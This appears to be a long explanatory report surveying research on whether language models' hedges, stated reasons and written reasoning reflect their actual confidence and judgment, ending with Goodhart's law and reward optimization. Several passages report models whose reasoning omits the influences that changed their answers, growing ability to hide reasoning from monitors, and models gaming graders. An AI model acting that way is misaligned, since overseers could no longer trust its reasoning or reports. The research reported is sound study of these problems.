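These tests assume that models use "perhaps" the way people do. A model might instead use the word in its own consistent way, which users could learn. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they collected the sentences containing a given phrase, estimated the model's internal confidence in each sentence by resampling, and averaged the estimates. They treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

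The average confidence for each phrase was similar, although confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. This happens when a model uses both "perhaps" and "almost certainly" whether its confidence is high or low, so the average for each phrase ends up near the overall average. Liu and Cohan measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the phrase averages by their mean, which gave 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean for GPT-5 were 0.8, for example, most of its phrase averages would fall between about 0.67 and 0.93.

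The phrases also changed meaning from one kind of question to another. Liu and Cohan used each phrase's average confidence on one dataset to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for questions from the same dataset and 0.26 for questions from a different one.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but mainly because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from .88 to .27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

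Steyvers and Peters report that modern models match people's understanding of hedging words fairly well when asked to translate between the words and numerical probabilities. The models have more trouble using the words to describe their own uncertainty.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four models, and it moved the averages even closer together in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This supports the suspicion that the prompts work partly by making models sound moderately unsure more often.

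### Hesitation as a style

Reasoning models fill their thinking traces with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check that", which readers may take as evidence of careful thought. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined where this language comes from. They compared two small models with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

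On graduate-level questions, the training made Llama 3.1 8B's texts about nine times as long and lowered their decisiveness, as scored by a judge model, from 0.80 to 0.46. But two estimates of the model's internal confidence rose. The one based on its internal states went from 0.84 to 0.89, and the one based on the probabilities it gave to possible next words went from 0.74 to 0.79.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn humble language as a style. It comes from two small models trained to copy another model's text, so it may not apply to large models that developed their reasoning in other ways. Hesitant language may also have a use that these measures don't capture. Writing "let me check that" can lead a model to check a step and find a mistake, even if it had been confident in that step.

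Gani and colleagues also show that the estimate of internal uncertainty depends on the method. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated .63 with one estimate, confidence based on next-word probabilities, but only .10 with another, confidence based on resampling. To resample a step, they kept the earlier steps fixed and had the model continue from there ten times, so that each new step would be comparable to the original. The low correlation could mean that the hedges are unfaithful, or that a single number doesn't capture all of a model's uncertainty. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty to put into words.

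### Turning the hedging up and down

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change how uncertain a model sounds by intervening on its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If hedging were simply a readout of uncertainty, changing how uncertain the model sounds would also change how uncertain it is.

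They first had three small models answer trivia questions, while a larger model scored how much each answer hedged. They then selected the questions with the most hedged answers and those with the least hedged ones. For each group, they averaged the model's activations at the last word of the question, before any answer had appeared. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{hedged}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{unhedged}})$$

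Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model. After scaling $r$ to length 1, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was answering:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

The answers became more hedged when $\alpha$ was positive and less hedged when it was negative. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

Ji and colleagues then compared hedging with the model's uncertainty about what answer to give. They sampled many answers, grouped together those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

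$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the probability that an answer belongs to group $g$. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this entropy and hedging was .59 on one dataset, .38 on another and only .05 on the third.

The measure may account for part of the lowest figure. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its answers all have the same meaning, so their entropy is low. Llama refused to answer 43% of the questions in that dataset. But refusals can't explain all of the mismatch, because Ji and colleagues also found many wrong answers that sounded certain even though the model's other answers disagreed with them.

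To reduce these confident errors, they increased the hedging whenever uncertainty about meaning was higher than the hedging suggested. The table gives Llama's averages over the three datasets:

| Share of questions (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| All wrong answers | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Refusals | 19.1 | 27.9 |

Changing the model's activations along the hedging direction reduced confident errors by about ten percentage points, but only about three of those points became hedged errors. The rest of the drop came with an increase in refusals, and the model also gave fewer correct answers. Random changes to the activations reduced confident errors too. On one dataset, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random changes and to 26.2% with the hedging direction. On another, random changes had about three-quarters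 of the effect of the hedging direction.

The experiment supports the skeptic's view that a model can hedge more or less without any change in what it knows, but it also gives some support to the view that hedges carry information. Using hedging together with uncertainty about meaning generally predicted wrong answers better than using uncertainty about meaning alone. For Qwen2.5 on the third dataset, hedging alone had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for uncertainty about meaning.

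### Training models to report their errors

Other evidence suggests that models carry more information about their errors than they usually express. Steyvers and Peters report that even GPT-3.5, a very old model, had an AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions, despite being overconfident. This is roughly like the model in the earlier table that gives ratings of "100%" and "80%", which are useful but need correcting. Steyvers and Peters also say that confidence estimated from the probabilities a model assigns to its words tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states.

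The wider research is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that leading models predict their own success on tasks better than chance, but that these predictions don't improve with experience of the task. In debates that only one side could win, models tended to become more certain as the argument went on, and both sides could report high confidence.

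One reason for overconfidence is that ordinary training on questions with known answers gives a model no reason to report doubt. A correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracting a Brier penalty from its reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

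Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it outputs 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 and its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible for that answer.

More generally, a model that honestly reports a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would have a negative expected reward if it reported that chance honestly, but it could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

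Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
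|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Similar to training | Correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets | No training | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other datasets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness scored the same as a model that claims to be 100% sure every time. Adding the confidence penalty made its confidence ratings informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and much of the benefit carried over to other datasets. On questions similar to the training set, though, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration. A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would score 0.24, not much worse than the 0.21 achieved with the penalty.

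Training can also aim to match a model's stated confidence to its internal uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how consistent the model's repeated answers were. The model also had to predict how many of its scores would match. Among answers whose scores matched better than average, training gave more weight to those with better predictions. The researchers trained on one dataset and found improvements across ten tasks.

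In this system, another language model turns the scores into hedges by choosing phrases that suit each level of confidence. The researchers separated scoring from wording partly because training a model directly on its wording could make it repeat a few phrases. Hedges can therefore be informative if they are based on a good estimate of uncertainty. But a model that has consistently learned something false can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and confident wording would then match its answers without being accurate.

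How far confidence training generalizes depends on what changes between training and testing. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a measure of discrimination before and after training on questions from three datasets:

| Test questions | Before training | After training on the same confidence task | After training on a different confidence task |
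|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (in training) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Medical (not in training) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Legal (not in training) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With the same confidence task, training helped on medical questions the model hadn't seen in training, but hardly at all on legal ones. When the confidence task changed, the benefit disappeared for all three kinds of question. The variety of the training also mattered, since training on trivia alone raised the measure on general knowledge and reasoning only from 0.57 to 0.59. These results suggest that models learn to report confidence in a particular way, and give little reason to expect that training on factual questions will make their hedges informative in advice about a family quarrel.

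### What users take from the wording

Hedges can help only if users notice them and interpret them correctly. Steyvers and Peters say that people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty, so an answer without any may seem more dependable than it is. They add that an answer's length can sway users, citing Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). People who know little about a subject may be especially vulnerable, because they are worse at judging whether someone is an expert in it.

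A model's wrong answer about a medicine may seem better informed if it has three paragraphs of plausible explanation instead of a single sentence, even though the model can write the extra paragraphs without having any more information.

According to the survey of metacognition, users judge a model's accuracy better when its expressed confidence matches its internal confidence and separates right answers from wrong ones. Hedging every answer might make users more cautious in general, but they would still have to guess which answers to doubt. Calibrated hedging also faces a commercial obstacle, since people tend to prefer answers that sound certain and developers train models partly on people's preferences.

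### When there is no answer key

The tests of verbal and numerical confidence mostly use questions with a known answer. Yona and colleagues leave out ambiguous questions, Damani and colleagues need the right answer to calculate their reward, and Ji and colleagues leave ethical dilemmas to future work. If Willa asks a model whether her children should compromise over money, there may be a right answer, but researchers have no agreed way to determine it. They can't tell what share of the model's "70% sure" verdicts are right, so they can't measure its calibration or discrimination on such questions.

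Researchers can still ask the question 20 times, but the results are harder to interpret. If the model recommends a compromise every time, the considerations may clearly favor one, or training may have given the model a habit of recommending compromise. Or the model may find the case close each time and still choose the same side. A person who thinks the arguments favor compromise by 55 to 45 will recommend it whenever anyone asks, and can honestly call the case close. A resampling test would treat that hedge as unfaithful. If the model's verdicts split evenly, the arguments may be balanced, or the model may be reacting to chance differences in how each answer began.

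Researchers could use expert opinion in place of an answer key. For example, in the test of social scenarios that PsyPost described, a chatbot could state how likely it is that the experts chose the same action. Good calibration would show that the chatbot can predict what experts think, but not that it knows which side has the better argument when they disagree.

The factual parts of a moral problem are easier to test. We can eventually check whether Willa's son repaid a loan, or whether the siblings were still speaking a year later. A model that is often wrong about such things when it sounds sure is a poor adviser, even if its discussion of fairness is balanced. Good results on these forecasts would not show whether it gives fairness the right weight.

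Some hedges in personal advice are accurate whether or not the model has thought about the case. "I can't know your whole family history" is true in reply to any stranger's letter, so it is as uninformative as saying "60% sure" about every trivia question. A hedge is more useful if it names the missing fact that would change the advice, such as whether a son has been exploiting his sister. A researcher can then supply that fact and see whether the advice changes.

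## Whether the stated considerations drive the verdict

Suppose a model tells Willa that her son is short of money, that her daughter feels cheated, and that the two will need each other when they are old, and then advises a compromise. Those considerations may have led to the advice. Or the model may recommend compromise in nearly every family quarrel and add the considerations that such answers usually mention. The text could read the same either way.

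Researchers have three ways to investigate whether the stated reasons drive the advice. They can change a fact that the reasons depend on, for instance by making the son the richer of the two, and see whether the advice changes. They can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the weather on the day of the quarrel, and see whether the advice stays the same. They can also check whether the reasons support the action the model chose.

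All three need care. Advice can rightly stay the same when one good reason is removed if the others are enough, so it is best to change a fact that the model treated as decisive. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so researchers have to run both versions many times before they attribute a difference to the edit. Comparing reasons with actions will detect a model that argues for honesty and then recommends a lie, but it won't detect stated reasons that fit the choice and played no part in it.

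Few evaluations do any of this. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, cite a review that found that evaluations of models' justifications don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. They also distinguish mentioning a consideration from using it.

### Finding the facts that matter

A consideration can't drive a model's verdict if the model never identifies it. Test cases usually make the relevant considerations easy to identify, because their writers leave out morally irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models with and without this help.

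Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published collections. Six models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about each vignette: which features matter morally, how much weight each deserves, why it matters, what to conclude, and what else they would need to know. For each vignette, the researchers kept the best of the four to six human answers. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and picked the better one on each question.

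The researchers turned these choices into a score $\beta$ for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0. The score gives the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one:

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Across the six models and five questions, the models did significantly better than the non-experts in 13 of 30 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

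For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. GPT-4o rewrote the stories to remove morally loaded language and mix the relevant facts with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters.

The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the non-expert's:

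| Model | Standard vignettes | Relevant facts among irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at finding what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. None differed clearly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini missed more of the important facts it was given than people did, but it was still better at saying what further information it would need, which is a marker of humility and wise reasoning.

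The reversal is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't show that irrelevant detail caused it. The second set of stories also lacked loaded wording and was new to the models, and different people wrote and judged the answers. A cleaner experiment would present the same story with and without the irrelevant detail. In both experiments, the human answers were hand-picked and therefore hard to beat, and all six models are now old.

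Raters didn't find the philosophers' answers better than the public's on any question. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases, or they may have one that untrained raters can't recognize. In the second case, the raters could have missed good judgment in models too.

### Changes that should make no difference

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a morally irrelevant detail, such as a bad smell earlier in the day, affects a model's choice in a dilemma, such as whether to ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers collected 30 short passages and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. They placed each passage before a dilemma, joined by the word "Later", and measured how likely the model was to choose the action that follows a common moral rule.

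The worst result came from a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in which unpleasant passages lowered this probability by more than 30% on average in cases with a clearly better option. Pleasant and neutral passages lowered it too, so part of the effect came from adding any text. Measured against neutral passages, the largest average drop in any model was a little over 10%.

GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, was steadier. Unpleasant passages had no significant effect on how it judged other people's conduct, but they made it somewhat less likely to choose the rule-following action in the clear cases. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) adds a narrator's mood to moral situations and reports larger shifts in the smaller of the seven models it compares. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent effect of size within model families.

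Such influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. So some sensitivity to mood doesn't rule out having judgment.

One model's written reasoning suggests how the distractors work. After a passage about a messy roommate, Qwen3 4B noted that the user might be in a bad mood and used this to estimate what the user would do next. A bad mood rarely affects what a person should do. The model may have predicted the user's behavior instead of answering the researchers' moral question, which is an easy mistake for a system trained to continue text about people.

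Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a more worrying effect of wording. The models leaned towards answering "no" however a question was phrased, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice. Someone who thinks Willa should confront her son ought to answer yes to "Should she confront him?" and no to "Should she let it go?", but a model with this bias could answer no to both. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

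*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies behind these findings. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 Americans. The second tested logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas with 474 more people, and the third used everyday conflicts from Reddit. Both biases appeared in the models each time. People often prefer inaction too, but they showed no general tendency to answer "no".

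The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot training seems to be the source of the biases, at least in this family of models.

These biases are a particular problem for anyone who scores wise reasoning. A model that advises Willa to wait because she may not know the whole story sounds humble, and a coder would probably give it credit. But if rephrasing her question would have led the model to advise her to act, her limited knowledge didn't decide its advice.

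### Testing both kinds of change together

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports an experiment that changed both relevant and irrelevant details for nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one of its three scenarios, an AI agent in technical support can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They also worded the scenario five ways without changing any relevant fact, and ran each combination of price and wording 100 times.

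Most models recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth. Only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs showed a substantial reversal, although a model that ignored the stakes altogether would also have shown none.

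Changing only the wording, with the stakes held fixed, shifted the rate at which the same models chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest shift was more than 50 points. These figures are each model's largest shift across 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, but chance can't account for them, because the standard error of a rate based on 100 runs is at most 5 points.

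If a model nearly always acts under one wording and almost never does under another, the wording determines its verdict. A small nudge may sway even a careful judge when the arguments are nearly balanced, but a model that reaches a firm verdict under each wording isn't treating the case as close.

The researchers also added facts that settled each dilemma. In a scenario about a bank's data policy, the company's legal team reported that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the details from those documents. GPT-5.4 handled every settled version of this scenario correctly, even though its choices in the unsettled versions were erratic. The ability to respond to a decisive fact therefore seems to be separate from the ability to choose consistently without one.

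Three scenarios are a small sample, and each one forced the model into a single choice under time pressure. Within those limits, the results suggest that the models' verdicts often depend on relevant facts, but that word choice can have just as large an effect.

### Comparing reasons with choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how well reasons match actions, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning. People think about punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, appeal to social expectations and rules at the middle two, and appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights at the highest two.

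The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. One was the trolley problem, and another was Kohlberg's own story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They asked each question directly, with a request to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses:

| Stage of reasoning | Models' responses | Typical for people |
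|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | About 30% |
| 4 | 10% | About 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | About 20% |

The models' profiles hardly varied between dilemmas, with the average stage ranging from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Some models gave reasoning from the top two stages but chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that produces it in people.

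The near-identical profiles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two answers can share a stage while relying on entirely different facts. An answer about Heinz might be based on saving his wife's life, and an answer about a broken promise might be based on a friend's trust, yet both could count as stage 5. The consistency statistic in the paper's appendix measures whether the same models score higher than the others on every dilemma, so it doesn't settle this either. It would stay high even if every model dropped a whole stage on the same dilemma.

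The choice of dilemmas also matters. Textbooks have discussed Heinz and the trolley for decades, largely in terms of rights and principles, so the models had plenty of high-stage answers to learn from. New dilemmas might bring out a different mix of stages. Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's theory, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that its top stages resemble what developers train models to write. High scores could partly reflect that resemblance.

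The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far the models differ from people. In one place, it reports a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 on a measure of divergence between two distributions, but in another it puts every model above 0.60. The percentages in the table above still show a large difference.

The mismatch between reasons and actions bears most directly on whether the considerations drive the verdict. Kasat and colleagues found an overall association of 0.61 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), so reasons and actions were broadly aligned in most models. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two models trained specifically to reason.

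Even the gaps are hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than choices. A person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it, so calling an action "stage 3" requires an extra assumption about who would choose it. Asking whether the model's argument supports the option it picked would be more informative. On the present evidence, models use the language of principle by default, but it is much less clear that this language is unrelated to their choices.

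### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model's stated reasons can match its choice perfectly because the model wrote them to fit that choice. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they often test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option. They then read the model's reasoning in the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning contained an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

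Reasoning that leaves out one influence on a model's answer can still affect that answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether reasoning has an effect by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. They found that reliance on the written steps varied a lot between tasks, and that larger models tended to rely on them less.

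Moral verdicts may be especially easy to reach without written reasoning. A model often needs the intermediate steps of a long calculation to get the right result, so those steps are likely to matter. But in one experiment, Shaw and colleagues limited the models to three tokens (short pieces of text), and the models still chose between helping and ignoring the hit-and-run victim. If a model can give a verdict without written reasoning, the considerations it writes before the same verdict may have added nothing.

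However, when Shaw and colleagues let models reason first, the unpleasant passages had less influence on their verdicts in the clear cases. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the passages' influence in two models. So the reasoning improved some verdicts, although the comparison doesn't show which parts of it mattered.

Visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to a model's judgment. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what it shows.

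Researchers can also count how often a model's answer changes after phrases such as "wait, let me check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. After reaching a first answer, the models mostly confirmed it and rarely changed it. Training models on texts with more reflection improved their results, but mainly by making the first answer better.

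Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, went further and blocked models from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". The maximum reduction in reasoning length ranged from 27% to 51% across model families, with little or no loss of performance.

These results, together with the evidence that models can pick up hesitant phrasing as a style, are a reason not to give credit for the phrases themselves. Checking may still be worthwhile because it occasionally corrects an answer, and the experiments only cover problems with definite answers, mostly in mathematics. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model reverses its advice after writing "but consider the daughter's side" in a case like Willa's.

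### Cross-examination and sequences of decisions

Henselmans and colleagues test a model's moral arguments with questions it may not have prepared for, much as a lawyer tests a witness whose story may be rehearsed. The model first reasons about a dilemma and gives a verdict with a justification. A judge model then identifies the type of argument and asks the standard critical questions for that type. For an appeal to consequences, these might include how likely the consequences are and whether the argument ignores others. The first model answers, and two judge models score its defence.

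The test has covered nine models and 200 dilemmas. Seven models failed on some part of their defence in 1 to 13% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% and Llama 3.3 in 51%, although Llama's tendency to ignore the required answer format may have affected its result. Most defences stayed on topic and rested on reasonable claims. This counts against the strongest version of the facsimile problem, which holds that an imitated argument should fail as soon as someone questions its steps.

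Defences that gave poor grounds for their conclusions hedged more, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the others. Models contradicted themselves outright in only about 2% of cases. More often, they stated a position and then qualified it under questioning.

A scorer who counts hedges as humility would have rewarded many of these weaker defences. But the cross-examination may be too harsh on them, because its scoring can't distinguish a model that backs away from a difficult question from one that recognizes a good objection. If Willa points out that her son has been lying about his debts, an adviser is right to narrow the original advice.

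The researchers also compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification after it. Depending on the model, the type of argument differed in roughly 20 to 42% of dilemmas. Appeals to consequences were more common in the justifications (16%) than in the reasoning (8%). A reader who saw only the justification could therefore misjudge how the model had reasoned. Some of the difference may be noise, since a single judge model classified all the arguments and some fit more than one type.

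A successful defence still doesn't show that the argument produced the verdict. Good lawyers can answer questions about a case they don't believe in. Several of the models that defended their verdicts well here also took part in the experiment with the upgrade and the data policy, where rewording changed their decisions. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that a model that can defend a verdict may not be able to keep it consistent.

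Piran's test comes closer to measuring whether the verdict depends on the stated considerations, because it introduces new facts and new pressure in turn over a sequence of decisions about releasing a data file. The plan also includes removing evidence. If a model says it paused the release because of an audit, researchers would delete the audit and see whether the model still pauses.

This test has not yet produced results that bear on wisdom. Piran has published simulations and a small exploratory study of 71 evaluation records. That study used an earlier scoring scheme and doesn't validate the new one. The 12 model families planned for the full study may be too few. In a simplified simulation where the wisdom scores did improve predictions of decision quality, simulated studies with 12 families detected the improvement about 74% of the time, and those with eight families detected it about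 half the time.

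## What happens when the markers are rewarded

Developers can use a score for wise reasoning to train a model as well as to test it. The model answers many questions, a scorer grades the answers, and training makes the highly graded kinds of answer more common. The scorer may follow a rubric, or it may be a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers raters prefer. In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the good judgment the developer wants, and training rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not it reflects good judgment.

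Goodhart's law predicts that the score will then become a worse guide to judgment. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. They often occur together but have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. A family that hires the adviser with the highest score for wise reasoning probably gets someone who both judges and talks better than average, since talking well also raises the score. Manheim and Garrabrant think this form is unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

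Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure far beyond the range in which anyone has studied it. Among ordinary replies to a letter about a family quarrel, those that consider three viewpoints may well be better than those that consider one. A model trained to mention viewpoints might list thirty, and the reader could still not know what to do.

In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what normally produces it. If an editor adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, all the humility scores go up, but nobody has thought more carefully or gained better judgment. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

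Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A con man who knows that a widow listens for admissions of doubt may tell her he could be wrong about an investment. Incentives can also create the problem. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a model that has learned what its grader rewards could produce it whether or not it helps the user.

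### A worked example

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an answer's score $S$ is the sum of its judgment $J$ and its style $T$. The two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, but judgment has a standard deviation of 1 and style has one of 2. The expected judgment of an answer with score $s$ is then:

$$E[J \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_T^2} = s \times \frac{1}{1 + 4} = \frac{s}{5}$$

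An answer that scores 5 is in the top 1.3%, but on average only 1 of those points comes from judgment and the other 4 come from style. About 13% of answers with this score show below-average judgment. If the scorer could see judgment directly, every answer in the top 1.3% would have a judgment of at least 2.2.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how much judgment and style vary can discount the score. A developer who applies the discount will expect 1 instead of 5. But the answers stay in the same order, so the discount doesn't help anyone find a wiser one.

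More selection still helps in this example, since an answer that scores 10 has an expected judgment of 2. But this result depends on style being normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are much more common because the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If style is heavy-tailed and judgment isn't, a huge score most likely comes from ordinary judgment and an extremely appealing style.

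Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selection can then lose its whole benefit. As the required score rises, the expected judgment of the answers that reach it falls back to the average. The table compares the normal case with a heavy-tailed one that has the same standard deviation of 2 (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled):

| Score | Expected judgment, normal style | Expected judgment, heavy-tailed style |
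|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

When style is heavy-tailed, moderate selection for high scores is still useful, but beyond some point a higher score indicates worse judgment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines the effect of optimization. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

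The proof by Kwa and colleagues requires judgment and style to be independent, and judgment to have a sufficiently lighter tail than style. If the two are independent but style is light-tailed, expected judgment instead rises without limit, as long as judgment has no upper limit.

It also matters whether style is independent of judgment, as another of their examples shows. Suppose style has a standard deviation of 2 among people whose judgment is within one standard deviation of average, and has no effect on anyone else's score. Perhaps the best judges all talk like the blunt aunt. Style still averages zero at every level of judgment and has no heavy tail. But nearly all the very highest scores go to eloquent people from the middle group, so expected judgment at the top can't keep rising. Its limit is one standard deviation above average, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because very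 high scores favor the upper end of the middle group.

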